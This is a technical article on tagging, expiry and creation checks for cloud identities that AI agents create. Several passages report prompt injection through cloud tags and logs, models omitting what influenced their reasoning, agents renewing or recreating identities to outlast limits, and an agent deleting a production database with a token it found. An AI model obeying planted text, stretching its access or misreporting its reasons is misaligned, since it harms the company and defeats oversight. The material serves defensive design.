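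- If a program creates the identity for a signed-in user and names no sponsor, that user normally becomes the sponsor. Entra makes an exception for users with agent administrator roles.
- If the request names other sponsors, Entra does not add the user.
- If a program creates the identity without a user, it has to name a person or a supported type of group.

The sponsor is not a reliable record of the originating human, although the first rule can make them look like the same person. The user won't be the sponsor if the request named somebody else, and a later change of sponsor can remove the original name. A group is a sensible sponsor because it doesn't depend on one employee staying, but it doesn't identify who made the request. The sponsor requirement also covers only agent identities and blueprints, so an agent that creates an ordinary service principal, as Dern's did, could leave it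 without a sponsor.

Accounts conflict on what happens when a sponsor leaves. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, Entra automatically makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor. Microsoft's page on sponsor tasks instead lists this transfer as a step administrators can add to a lifecycle workflow, an automated procedure for employees who change jobs or leave. Simform, a software company, says that only a configured workflow protects the customer.

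Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* supports the first account but adds a serious drawback. Without a workflow, the agent keeps its permissions after the transfer, and the manager is not notified that they are now responsible for it.

An administrator can check which description is correct by removing a test sponsor. The company should set up the workflow in either case, because a manager who has not heard about an agent will not review it. It also needs to keep the directory's manager records up to date, or the transfer may go to the wrong person. Newer Entra policies may also help. Entradiff's *Agent Default Inactivity Policy*, a summary of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists settings that include periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors.

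A new sponsor who finds an unfamiliar agent identity can disable it while making enquiries. This is fairly safe, but according to Entradiff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), an owner or administrator has to restore anything a sponsor disables or deletes by mistake.

If the engineer leaves, B keeps the tag u-4821, and the company should never reassign that number. The departure is a reason to review the identities that carry it, but not to relabel them.

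### Keeping names out of the tags

Tags are useful because many people and programs can read them, but this creates a privacy problem when tags identify employees. In Entra, any user can view agent identities and their sponsors without an administrator role. If a company's tags were equally open and contained names, a colleague could list everything an employee had asked agents to do. Together with the creation reasons, the list might reveal a confidential investigation or planned redundancies. An attacker with read access could use the tags to find employees whose agents create accounts, and then try to deceive them.

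The objection is a good reason to leave out names, but not to drop the field. The tag can contain a staff number such as u-4821, with the matching name in a directory that only investigators and a few administrators can open. Similarly, when a request comes on behalf of a user in IAM Identity Center, AWS's service for managing employees' access, CloudTrail records an opaque user ID and a reference to the directory that holds the user. Jones and colleagues also advise companies to put as little personal data in tokens as possible, and mention pseudonymous users as one option.

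The number should not be one that appears on badges or in email signatures. A hash of the employee's email address is no better, because anybody with a staff list could hash every address and look for a match. Even a well-chosen number gives limited protection, because a colleague who knows that the engineer requested the database move can recognise u-4821 on every other identity.

A new random value for each request would prevent this, but administrators would have to check the directory to see whether two identities came from the same person. For most internal accounts, one number per employee is probably the better compromise, with random values for sensitive work such as investigations.

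Client D needs different treatment because an outside vendor holds its registration. The company could give each vendor a different pseudonym for the engineer so that vendors could not combine their records. South and colleagues mention such identifiers as a way to limit tracking of agents across services.

The restricted directory slows investigations. Staff who respond to incidents at night need a way to open it, and the company should log each lookup to discourage people from browsing out of curiosity. It also has to keep former employees' entries for as long as any identity is tagged with their numbers. If it deleted the engineer's entry while B was still running, u-4821 could no longer be matched to a person.

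## The creation reason: recording what the identity is for

An administrator who finds service account B a year after the database move may no longer be able to ask the engineer about it. The creation reason helps her decide whether the company still needs B. A program can also compare the reason with the permissions the sub-agent requested.

Many companies lack this information for their existing accounts. Philip Shteyn, chief technology officer at Offroad, told the trade publication SC Media that organisations often do not know why a non-human identity exists, whether it still needs its permissions, or what would break if somebody removed it. Fear of breaking something is a common reason to leave an old account alone. With a recorded purpose, the administrator knows where to look first, although she should also check the logs, because other programs may have started using B since it was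 created.

### Three forms of the field

Suppose the sub-agent created B so that a program could compare the old and new copies of the reporting database. That job needs only read access. The change ticket for the whole move is CHG-2207.

| Form | B's reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | "Temporary account to verify reporting tables after the move" | A program has to interpret it |
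| Purpose code from a fixed list | read-reporting-db | It doesn't say which piece of work needed the access |
| Task reference | CHG-2207 | It doesn't say which part of the work B was for |

Free text can explain a case that a fixed list doesn't cover. However, two runs may describe the same purpose in different words, and a program that compares purposes with permissions has to interpret each description.

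Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how well AI models do something similar. The models read descriptions of office tasks at an invented company and predicted which of 15 permissions each task needed. Results for the two stronger models on 100 test tasks were:

| Model | Tasks given an unnecessary permission | Tasks denied a necessary one |
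|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for this job | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model shown six examples | 42% | 11% |

No setting of either model met the standard that Noyan set in advance for real use, which included denying a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks. Noyan also warns that an attacker who can influence the task description can get the model to grant too much access. The models were given task descriptions rather than reasons for creating accounts, but a one-line reason would probably give a model even less information.

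A program can look up a purpose code in a table without having to interpret it. Noyan's results offer some support for this approach. For one permission, sending email outside the company, a fixed list replaced the small model's judgement. The share of tasks denied something they needed then fell from 21% to 18%, and the accuracy of the permissions granted improved.

The codes have to be specific. In Noyan's test, a single permission to read databases accounted for about a third of the remaining risk from over-granting, because it covered both harmless and sensitive data. A code such as "read-database" would have the same problem. Someone also has to keep the list up to date, or agents will pick a vague code like "other" whenever nothing fits.

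A task reference points to a fuller account of the work, usually written by a person before the agent started. The administrator can also use it to check whether the work is over. If CHG-2207 closed last spring, B is a candidate for deletion. As with run records, the company has to keep the ticket for as long as B exists.

The best choice for most companies is a purpose code plus a task reference, here "read-reporting-db" and "CHG-2207". The code records what access B should have, and the ticket describes the work that required it. For a scheduled job without a ticket, the job number can serve as the reference. Any free text can go in the log entry for B's creation, where investigators can still find it. A neutral code and a ticket number also help keep work confidential, because they reveal little to colleagues who can read the tags but not open the ticket.

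### Checking the purpose against the permissions

The comparison needs a table that lists the permitted actions for each purpose. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) gives a formal version for tasks, which also works for purpose codes. One function, τ_tools(t), lists the tools or resources that task t needs. Another, τ_trans(t, s), lists the actions that the task needs on each resource s, such as read, write or execute. The permitted set is every pair that the two functions produce:

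```
Π(t) = { (s, x) : s ∈ τ_tools(t) and x ∈ τ_trans(t, s) }
```

For "read-reporting-db", the set contains one pair, (reporting database, read). If R is the set of permissions requested for B, the request passes only if every pair in R is also in Π. In practice "read" would stand for a list of specific actions:

| Permission requested for B | Result |
|---|---|
| List the tables in the reporting database | Allow |
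| Read rows in the reporting database | Allow |
| Write rows in the reporting database | Hold for a person to decide |
| Read rows in the payroll database | Refuse |
| Create further accounts | Refuse |

The company could also refuse the write request, but holding it makes sense because it concerns the right database and the sub-agent may have chosen too narrow a code. The other two failures are unrelated to the stated purpose.

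Anything missing from the table fails, a rule known as default deny. *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (2025) applies this rule to an agent that registers its user for a phone app. The agent is allowed to read emails that could contain the verification code, but any attempt to send an email fails because the task's policy does not allow it.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) already has a tool for this kind of comparison. According to AWS, its CheckNoNewAccess function tests whether a policy, the document that lists an identity's permissions, grants any access that a reference policy does not, and returns PASS or FAIL. A company could write one reference policy for each purpose code and compare B's policy with the one for "read-reporting-db". In an example on the AWS security blog, the function runs automatically whenever a developer proposes policy changes, and a second check then looks for critical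 permissions.

AWS's *Checks for validating policies* says that the analysis covers only the policies it receives and that customers must test their reference policies themselves. If the reporting database keeps its own list of who may write to it, the company has to check that list separately. It also has to repeat the comparison whenever somebody changes B's permissions, because B could start with read access and gain write access a week later under the same code.

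A more serious weakness is that the agent may be free to choose the code. After a refusal, the sub-agent could repeat its request under "migrate-reporting-db", which allows writing. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish information that can inform an access decision from the authority to grant access. A purpose code should only inform the decision. The company therefore needs a second rule, set outside the agent, that limits which codes each ticket or agent may use. Noyan's design similarly gives a task a permission only if the permission is also within the department's fixed limits and doesn't form a forbidden combination with another.

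### Why the model's reason is a claim

A passing check shows that B's permissions fit "read-reporting-db", but not that the sub-agent created B for that purpose. The sub-agent might have picked the code because it was accurate, because it was the nearest match, or because it followed instructions planted on a web page. An AI model writes a reason the same way it writes any other text, and that reason can sound plausible without mentioning what influenced the model.

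Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested how often models acknowledge such influences. The experiment used 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Each model answered every question without a hint.
2. It then answered the question six more times, each time with a different kind of hint towards the same wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key.
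3. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced.
4. Another AI model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It also varied by hint, from 79.4% for the supposed answer key to 53.9% for the professor and 35.5% for a claim about the model's own earlier answer. These figures are imprecise, since a different way of judging the same cases raised the overall rate to 82.6%, and Young says that explicit hints may have made acknowledgement more likely.

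A rougher keyword count found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A creation reason is more like a final answer, because the model writes it for somebody else to read. However, the models were told to choose an option, not to explain what had influenced them, so the omission is less surprising than it would be in a field meant for recording a reason.

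Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested a situation closer to an agent's. They gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, in identical wording, either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. When their answers followed those preferences, all 15 models less often stated their decision to tailor the answer if the information came through the tool. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

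This matters for B because a planted web page would also reach the sub-agent through a tool. Telling models to name their sources was not a reliable fix either, because the gap in unacknowledged influence narrowed on seven models but widened on four.

The experiments show that a model can leave out what influenced it even when nobody has told it to hide anything, so a creation reason is weak evidence unless something else supports it. The percentages do not estimate how many creation reasons are false, because neither experiment tested identity tags or agents that create accounts.

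A purpose code makes the reason easier to check, though it doesn't make it true. Otsuka and colleagues define an AI agent's identity partly as the relationship between what somebody declares it to be and what others observe it doing, and they list checking an agent's intent as an unsolved problem. For B, the administrator can make a simpler comparison between the tag and the logs. If the tag is "read-reporting-db" and the logs show B connecting only to the billing system, the reason is wrong or out of date. The ticket also helps the administrator check the reason, particularly if the program that launched the agent supplied the ticket number.

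### Hostile text in the field

A false reason can also influence whoever reads it. "Required for the annual audit, do not delete" would fit in a short tag and might persuade a busy administrator to leave an attacker's account in place. If the reviewer is an AI agent, it may follow instructions written in the tag.

Orca Security, which sells cloud security software, demonstrated this with tags on a virtual machine. Its researchers wrote instructions in a tag and then asked an AI security assistant about the account that contained the machine, and the assistant followed them. The researchers also got it to suggest a misleading link, which would put the human user at risk even if the assistant could not change anything. They used a demonstration account and did not report how often the attacks failed, so this shows that the method can work but not how reliable it is.

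Moving free text to a log does not remove the danger, because AI agents read logs too. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted hostile commands in cloud logs and similar records, then asked eight models to investigate and fix problems. The test system intercepted the commands before they could do damage. The first dangerous command a model issued exactly copied the planted one in 0% to 86.2% of trials, depending on the model. When Shah told the models to report their findings and not carry out fixes, the rate was below 2% for seven of them, but the most vulnerable model still copied the command in 30% of trials. Some of the models were already old when tested in April 2026, so newer ones may do better.

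Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 hostile log entries and Google's detected none, although both detected the same text when it appeared outside a log.

The simplest remedy is to allow no free text in the tag. It helps to limit the code's length and to allow only lower-case letters, digits and hyphens, which rules out web addresses. But "delete-all-other-accounts" would pass both tests, so the code should also exactly match an entry in the list. The ticket reference should have a fixed format, such as "CHG-" followed by digits, and refer to a ticket that exists.

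Free text in the log needs different treatment because it can't be limited to a list of allowed values. The log viewer should display it as plain text, without working links, and show who or what wrote it. An AI reviewer can usually work from the purpose code, the ticket's status and B's recent activity instead. Orca recommends masking free text before it reaches a model, which here would mean replacing the explanation with a placeholder. The same applies to the ticket if a customer or other outsider could have written part of it.

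If the AI reviewer needs the full explanation, it should have read-only access and pass its recommendation to a person. Hostile text could still distort the recommendation, so the person should check B's permissions and activity directly in the company's systems.

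## Mandatory expiry: how an identity is made to end

A service account with an expiry tag of 17:00 will still work at 17:01 unless a program reads the tag and acts on it. If a company puts an expiry tag on every identity but enforces none of them, the tags only identify accounts that should have been removed.

### Three end dates

B has three end times: the date in its tag, the expiry of its credential, access key C, and the time when a person or process disables or deletes B. Suppose the platform's new keys last eight hours, and an hourly sweep ran just before 17:00 and will run again at 18:00.

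| End date | What sets it | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| The date in B's tag | The request to create B, within the company's limits | 17:00 |
| Key C's built-in expiry | The platform's limit on new keys | 21:30 |
| The end of B itself | The sweep | 18:00 |

B stops at 18:00, because a key works only while its account does. If the sweep failed that evening, C would work until 21:30. B would still exist after that, and anyone with the right permission could give it a new key.

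The company can enforce the tag's expiry date through the credential, the permissions or the sweep. These fail in different ways, so using more than one makes sense.

### Credentials that expire on their own

Google Cloud service account keys never expire by default. According to Google Cloud's *Restrict IAM service account usage*, an administrator can set an expiry time for all new keys in a project, folder or organisation. The platform then rejects each key after it expires, even if the agent that created it crashed halfway through the job.

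The limit must be one of eight values between one hour and 90 days, and four hours is not among them. For B, the company would have to choose between one hour, which might cut off the comparison of the two databases, and eight hours, which would let C outlast B's tag. The limit doesn't affect existing keys. Administrators can restrict it to service accounts with a particular tag, so a company could shorten the lifetime of new keys for agent-created accounts without affecting other accounts.

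A more basic weakness is that the limit expires only the key and leaves the account in place. A sub-agent with permission to create keys could give B another key at 21:29. Google has a separate setting that blocks new keys, but it would have blocked C as well.

Kubernetes runs software in "pods", which are groups of one or more containers, and can tie a program's credential, called a token, to its pod. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, the token expires when somebody deletes the pod or after a set time, one hour by default, and a background program renews it while the pod is running. If the work finishes early, deleting the pod ends the token early too, which a fixed expiry date can't do. However, Kubernetes still allows tokens that never expire, and an agent with the right permission could create one.

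### Permissions that lapse

AWS lets administrators write the time into an access rule. Its example allows an action only between 1 April and 30 June 2020. For B, the company could instead write a rule that refuses everything after 17:00:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "DateGreaterThan": { "aws:CurrentTime": "2026-10-07T17:00:00Z" }
  }
}
```

AWS checks permissions on every request, so this rule takes effect at 17:00 without a sweep. A rule that denies access after the expiry time is safer than one that allows access until then, because the database may have its own list of who can read it. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, access granted by such a list continues unless the identity's own policy explicitly denies it.

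The rule can't take its date from B's tag. AWS policies can contain variables, placeholders that AWS fills in when a request arrives, but date conditions don't accept them. The program that creates B therefore has to write 17:00 in both the tag and the policy, and changing the tag later has no effect on B's access. The "Z" means universal time, so a company in Berlin that entered its local time instead would give B two extra hours in summer.

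Auth0 describes a permission service that avoids the duplicate date. The service records an expiry with an agent's assignment to a customer account and compares that expiry with the current time whenever the agent tries to act. This works only for systems that check permissions through the service.

A lapsed permission also leaves the identity in place. Anyone who can edit B's policy could remove the rule and use B again.

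### The sweep

A sweep acts on the identity itself, so it works even when keys have no built-in expiry, as long as the platform lets a program list accounts and read their tags.

Kubernetes runs a similar job for tokens that its older versions generated automatically, without an end date. Every 24 hours, the job labels tokens invalid if nobody has used them for a year. It deletes them after another year without use. A user who still needs a token can remove the label to use the token again temporarily.

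That job removes tokens based on their last use instead of a fixed date. Last use would be a poor test for agent-created identities, because an attacker who found a forgotten token and used it every week would stop the job from ever removing it. The job also ignores tokens that people created by hand.

A sweep can fail without anybody noticing. It might lose its permissions, or a badly formatted date might stop it halfway through the list, leaving expired identities active. The company should set an alarm to go off if no sweep has finished in, say, two hours. The sweep should report any date it can't read and carry on. Missing dates should be rare if the creation check refuses requests without an expiry date.

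### The inheritance rule

The expiry date also has to take account of the parent identity. Otherwise an agent whose role is about to expire could create an account that lasts longer than the role. The policy prevents this with a simple rule:

```
child's expiry = the earlier of:
    parent's expiry
    child's creation time + permitted maximum
```

Suppose the company allows roles to last up to eight hours, and service accounts and OAuth clients up to four. Role A's parent, agent-role-build, is a permanent identity that the company set up, so only the eight-hour maximum limits role A, which lasts from 09:00 to 17:00. B's four hours would run from 13:30 to 17:30, but B expires at 17:00 because its parent, role A, expires then.

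A four-hour limit alone would not be enough. Just before 17:30, B could create another account that lasted until nearly 21:30, and that account could create a third. Each would obey the limit, but the series would never have to end. Under the inheritance rule, nothing descended from role A can last beyond 17:00 unless somebody extends role A.

The rule needs care with OAuth client D, which the sub-agent registered at 13:40 with a vendor administrator's token. The administrator's account doesn't expire, so the rule would let D last until 17:40. But the sub-agent obtained that token through role A, so the company should also count role A as a parent, making D expire at 17:00.

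### How long access can continue after expiry

The sweep doesn't run continuously, and some tokens keep working after the identity has gone. The latest moment at which somebody could still use an expired identity is:

```
expiry + sweep interval + remaining token life
```

With an hourly sweep and one-hour tokens that keep working after deletion, B's access could last until 19:00:

1. A sweep finishes just before 17:00 and leaves B alone, because B has not expired yet.
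2. Just before 18:00, a program uses key C to get a new one-hour token.
3. The next sweep deletes B at 18:00.
4. The token works until almost 19:00.

This worst case assumes every sweep succeeds, and it adds two hours to a planned life of three and a half hours. Running the sweep every five minutes would bring the limit down to 18:05. Any further improvement would have to come mostly from changes to the tokens.

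Platforms differ widely in how long tokens keep working after someone disables or deletes the identity. Google Cloud rejects a service account's existing access tokens once the account is disabled, so the last term in the sum is close to zero, though changes can take time to spread. CyberInsider reports that the security company Aikido found deleted Google API keys, a different kind of credential, still working up to 23 minutes later. Google called the delay expected and declined to change it.

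Temporary AWS credentials can last from 15 minutes to 36 hours. An administrator can make them useless sooner by removing the permissions behind them, though the change may take a few minutes to take effect. Kubernetes rejects a token soon after its pod is deleted, but an outside service that checks the token without contacting Kubernetes will accept it until it expires.

Microsoft's tokens are less predictable. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026), an ordinary Entra token lasts 60 to 90 minutes, but a token can last up to 28 hours under continuous access evaluation, which lets certain events cut it off early. The longer lifetime is reasonable only if the early cut-off works. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature supports programs' identities only for requests to Microsoft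 Graph, the interface through which programs reach data in Microsoft's services.

Even with Graph, the cut-off may not happen. *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* (michev.info) describes a test in which a token kept working for up to 24 hours after Entra issued it, although the tester had deleted the service principal. Such a token could allow access to B until 18:00 the next day. This was one person's undated test, and he suspected that licensing might be the cause. A company can check its own setup by deleting a test identity and timing how long its token keeps working.

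### The effect on the number of identities

Expiry also limits how many identities exist at once. If the rate of creation is steady, the average number alive is the rate multiplied by the average life. Suppose a company's agents create 40 identities an hour, day and night:

| Life of each identity | Identities alive |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | About 40 |
| 4 hours | About 160 |
| 24 hours | About 960 |
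| 7 days | About 6,720 |
| No expiry | 28,800 after 30 days, and still rising |

An hourly sweep adds about half an hour to an identity's average life, so the 160 would be closer to 180. An administrator could still check 180 identities in a day or two, but checking 28,800 would be impractical.

Exceptions can undo much of this. If 1% of the identities had no expiry, 288 of them would build up in 30 days, more than all the four-hour identities alive at that moment. Decisions about exceptions therefore affect the total more than the choice between a four-hour and a five-hour life.

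The count does not directly measure risk, because one administrator account can do more damage than a thousand accounts that only read a test database. Expiry also does not limit what an identity can do while it is still valid. Auth0 describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A coding agent had a problem with its credentials, found a token with enough permissions, and deleted the production database and its attached backups in nine seconds. Expiry would have helped only if the token had expired before the agent found it.

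### The fear of outages

Many companies avoid end dates because they worry that something important will stop working. The best recent evidence is about rotation, which means replacing an identity's credential while the identity continues. *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026), from the security training organisation SANS Institute, covers how often organisations rotate the credentials of non-human identities. More than 500 security professionals took part in the survey, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*.

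| Share of these credentials rotated every 90 days | Organisations |
|---|---|
| More than 75% | 8% |
| Fewer than half | 59% |
| Rate unknown | 15% |

SANS's headline figure is that 92% of organisations fail to rotate most of these credentials every 90 days, but this seems to include everyone outside the top 8%. If the answers don't overlap, about 18% of organisations are missing from the table, and they probably rotate between half and three quarters of their credentials, which is a majority. The 59% figure is safer, and still high.

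According to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*, SANS attributes slow credential rotation to teams that often fear a changed credential will break a service account and cause downtime. ITPro doesn't report how many respondents had this fear, so the survey is better evidence of slow rotation than of its cause. Greene (2026) writes in *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* that sponsors had no part in the survey's design or analysis. About 85% of respondents were in the United States.

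A survey by Delinea is consistent with SANS's result, though Delinea sells access management software and benefits from the impression that companies need new tools. Help Net Security's *The hidden risk of non-human identities in AI adoption* reports that 74% of organisations surveyed said non-human identities and AI agents need standing access, meaning permissions that are always on, to meet expectations for uptime. It also reports that 59% said they had no viable alternative.

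The fear that expiry will cause outages is reasonable. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had a 67-minute outage in March 2025 after a script sent new credentials to a development system instead of the production one. Google's announcement of its limit on key lifetimes, *Introducing time-bound key authentication for service accounts* (Liu and Nandigam, 2023), warned that developers are used to long-lived keys, so expiring ones could cause outages that are hard to diagnose. It recommended the limit mainly for work outside production and for temporary exceptions to a ban on keys. For companies that rotate keys, it recommended monitoring and warnings instead.

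Their advice is a good argument against suddenly putting a four-hour limit on every existing account. It is a weaker argument against expiry for B, which the sub-agent created for one job and which no other program should depend on. If B expires before the comparison of the two databases finishes, the company can run the comparison again.

Some agent-created identities need to last. If an agent installs a monitoring program that will run for years, the program's account can't expire after four hours. A person should then take over the account by naming a sponsor and choosing a longer period, perhaps 90 days, with a review before each renewal.

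### Warnings, renewal and disabling first

For shorter jobs, a warning and a simple way to renew prevent most surprises. For example, a program could notify the engineer and the sponsor at 16:30 that role A and service account B will expire in half an hour. The message should include each identity's purpose code, ticket and last use.

If the database move is running late, the engineer can extend role A until 20:00 and renew B. Renewing B at 16:30 restarts its four hours, which would end at 20:30, but the inheritance rule caps its expiry at 20:00. Renewing B alone would achieve nothing, because role A would still end at 17:00. The log should record who renewed each identity, and the originating human field should not change.

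If nobody answers, B should expire. The opposite default would keep forgotten accounts alive precisely because nobody was paying attention to them.

Warnings work less well at night, when the only person who knows about the job may be asleep. Whoever schedules an overnight job can approve a longer maximum for it in advance. Before the agent starts a step it can't safely interrupt, such as copying a large table, it should also check how much time is left.

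When an identity expires, the sweep should disable it before deleting it. Google Cloud's *Disable and enable service accounts* recommends this order because administrators can easily re-enable a disabled account. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for the disable command, adds that they should wait at least 24 hours and watch for problems before deleting the account. If the sweep disables B at 18:00 and a report fails that evening, an administrator can re-enable B while she finds out why the report needed it. Any of B's access tokens that have not expired will then work again too.

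A day's wait won't reveal every dependency. A program that runs on the first of each month could lose its account on the third, and nobody would notice for weeks. For identities that have been in use for months, the wait should cover at least one full cycle of the work. A longer wait doesn't extend access, because the identity is already disabled.

Disabling an AWS role takes more steps. According to AWS's *Delete roles or instance profiles*, an administrator changes the role's policies, for example to deny all access, and then revokes its current sessions. AWS also advises checking when the role was last used, which it tracks for 400 days. Deleting a role attached to a running virtual machine breaks the applications on that machine.

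### Why agents need a limit on renewal

An agent that can always postpone an expiry date effectively has a permanent identity. With a four-hour maximum, six renewals a day would keep B active indefinitely. An agent caught in a loop, or one following instructions planted by an attacker, could renew as easily as an agent with real work to finish. Dern's cost-cutting agent started reusing old identities because that was more efficient, and an agent could start renewing them for the same reason.

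Some automatic renewal is fine. Kubernetes renews a pod's token without anyone's approval, but only while the pod exists. Similarly, an agent can replace its tokens as often as the job requires until the identity behind them expires. A company might also let the agent extend an identity once, for instance by an hour, but never past the parent's expiry. Any longer extension should need a person's approval, and a system outside the agent has to enforce the limit. The agent also shouldn't be able to re-enable an identity that the sweep has disabled.

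A limit on renewals isn't enough if the agent can create replacements. The build agent works under agent-role-build, which doesn't expire, so it could create a new version of role A every eight hours. The company should therefore set a deadline for the whole task. For example, no identity created in run r-317 or its sub-agents' runs could last beyond midnight unless a person approved more time. For an agent that runs continuously, a person could approve a new deadline each week.

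The deadline should be generous enough that engineers rarely have to extend it, or their approvals will become automatic.

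## Refusing identities that lack the tags

The sweep can remove role A at 17:00 only if the role has an expiry tag. The best time to require the tag is when the build agent requests the role, because AWS can still refuse. If the role were created without the tag, an administrator would have to find it and work out who wanted it. Borah (2026) applies the same reasoning to ownership in *Governing AI Agent Identities*, arguing that a company should record a named owner when an agent's identity is created, not assign one later.

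### One request from start to finish

At 09:00 the build agent asks for role A:

1. The agent writes a request with the role's name, its trust policy and the four tags.
2. It sends the request through one of its tools. The tool may call AWS directly, pass a configuration file to the company's deployment pipeline, or ask another service to create the role.
3. AWS identifies the caller as agent-role-build and collects the facts that its rules can use, including the caller's own tags and the tags in the request.
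4. AWS compares these facts with the organisation's rules and the caller's permissions. One matching refusal overrides any permission.
5. If a permission allows the request and no rule refuses it, AWS creates the role together with its tags. Otherwise the agent gets an error and no role exists.

The company can put a creation check in several places:

| Place | What it can check | How an agent could avoid it |
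|---|---|---|
| The cloud's permission system | The tags in the request, against fixed values and patterns | By acting under an identity that the rule doesn't cover |
| An admission rule in Kubernetes | The whole request and the account that sent it | By creating the identity outside Kubernetes |
| The deployment pipeline | The configuration file, before anything exists | By calling the cloud directly |
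| A broker, a service that creates identities for agents | Anything the company's records contain | By calling the cloud directly, if its permissions allow that |

A pipeline check gives early feedback. According to AWS's *Enforce tagging consistency*, customers can check for required tags on resources they build with CloudFormation, Terraform or Pulumi, which create cloud resources from configuration files. But the build agent has its own AWS credentials and can bypass the pipeline, so the company also needs a rule in AWS itself.

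In Kubernetes, an admission rule examines a request after the system has checked the caller's permissions and before it stores the new object. Administrators write these rules in a small expression language called CEL. According to Kubernetes, an expression can read the new object, details of the request and the caller's permissions. This one requires all four fields and rejects empty values:

```
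has(object.metadata.annotations) &&
["agent-id", "originating-human", "creation-reason", "expiry"].all(k,
  k in object.metadata.annotations &&
  object.metadata.annotations[k] != "")
```

The fields are in annotations, one of two kinds of custom metadata in Kubernetes. The other kind, labels, can't contain a colon, so "build-agent:r-317" would not be a valid label.

### An AWS policy that requires the tags

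AWS lets a company set rules for all its accounts through service control policies. These never give anybody a permission, but they limit what other policies can allow. The following policy refuses to let an agent create a role or user without all four tags:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "RequireAgentId",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["iam:CreateRole", "iam:CreateUser"],
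      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "aws:PrincipalTag/PrincipalType": "Agent" },
        "Null": { "aws:RequestTag/agent-id": "true" }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "RequireOriginatingHuman",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["iam:CreateRole", "iam:CreateUser"],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "aws:PrincipalTag/PrincipalType": "Agent" },
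        "Null": { "aws:RequestTag/originating-human": "true" }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "RequireCreationReason",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["iam:CreateRole", "iam:CreateUser"],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "aws:PrincipalTag/PrincipalType": "Agent" },
        "Null": { "aws:RequestTag/creation-reason": "true" }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "RequireExpiry",
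      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["iam:CreateRole", "iam:CreateUser"],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "aws:PrincipalTag/PrincipalType": "Agent" },
        "Null": { "aws:RequestTag/expiry": "true" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

Each statement has two conditions. "StringEquals" limits the statement to callers with the tag "PrincipalType: Agent", which AWS tells customers to put on agents' roles. "Null" with the value "true" holds when the named tag is missing from the request. AWS refuses the request if both conditions hold in any of the four statements.

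The structure follows AWS's *Example SCPs for tagging resources*, which uses a separate refusal for each required tag on secrets and virtual machines. It also works for roles and users because, according to AWS, policies can check the tags in requests to create either. The build agent also needs the "iam:TagRole" and "iam:TagUser" permissions. Without them, AWS would refuse its tagged requests too, and the agent could not create any roles or users.

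If the policy listed all four tags under one "Null", it would be shorter but would refuse only requests that lacked all four, because AWS joins the keys in a condition with AND, according to its *Conditions with multiple context keys or values*. The policy would not block a role tagged with only an expiry date.

The operator "ForAllValues" can check that every tag in a request is on an approved list, but it also returns true when the request has no tags, as AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* explains. A rule that allowed requests based on this check alone would accept an untagged role.

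### Which callers the policy covers

The policy covers the build agent but misses its sub-agent. The sub-agent works under role A, and nothing in the four statements makes the build agent put "PrincipalType: Agent" on role A. The sub-agent could then create service account B, which would be a user in AWS, without any tags. A fifth statement with the same actions fixes this:

```
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": { "aws:PrincipalTag/PrincipalType": "Agent" },
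  "StringNotEquals": { "aws:RequestTag/PrincipalType": "Agent" }
}
```

Now every role or user that an agent creates must carry the agent tag, so the policy also applies to whatever those identities create. According to AWS, negative operators such as "StringNotLike" match when the key is missing. The fifth statement therefore refuses requests whose agent tag is missing or wrong.

The tag requirements are harder to apply when an agent uses a person's identity. If an engineer runs a coding assistant under her own AWS account, the caller has no agent tag. Many assistants reach AWS through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. AWS runs several MCP servers and adds a marker, "aws:ViaAWSMCPService", to requests that pass through them. The company could add policy statements that apply the same tag requirements to requests with this marker. These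 statements are worth having because, according to AWS, one of these servers can call more than 15,000 AWS operations.

An assistant that can run shell commands can call AWS directly instead of using an MCP server. AWS acknowledges that its marker is missing from direct calls and from calls made through MCP servers that customers run. To cover those cases, a company can require the tags from everyone in the accounts where assistants run, or remove the permission to create roles from engineers' everyday accounts. Removing the permission is usually better, because few engineers need to create roles every day and an agent using their credentials could misuse it.

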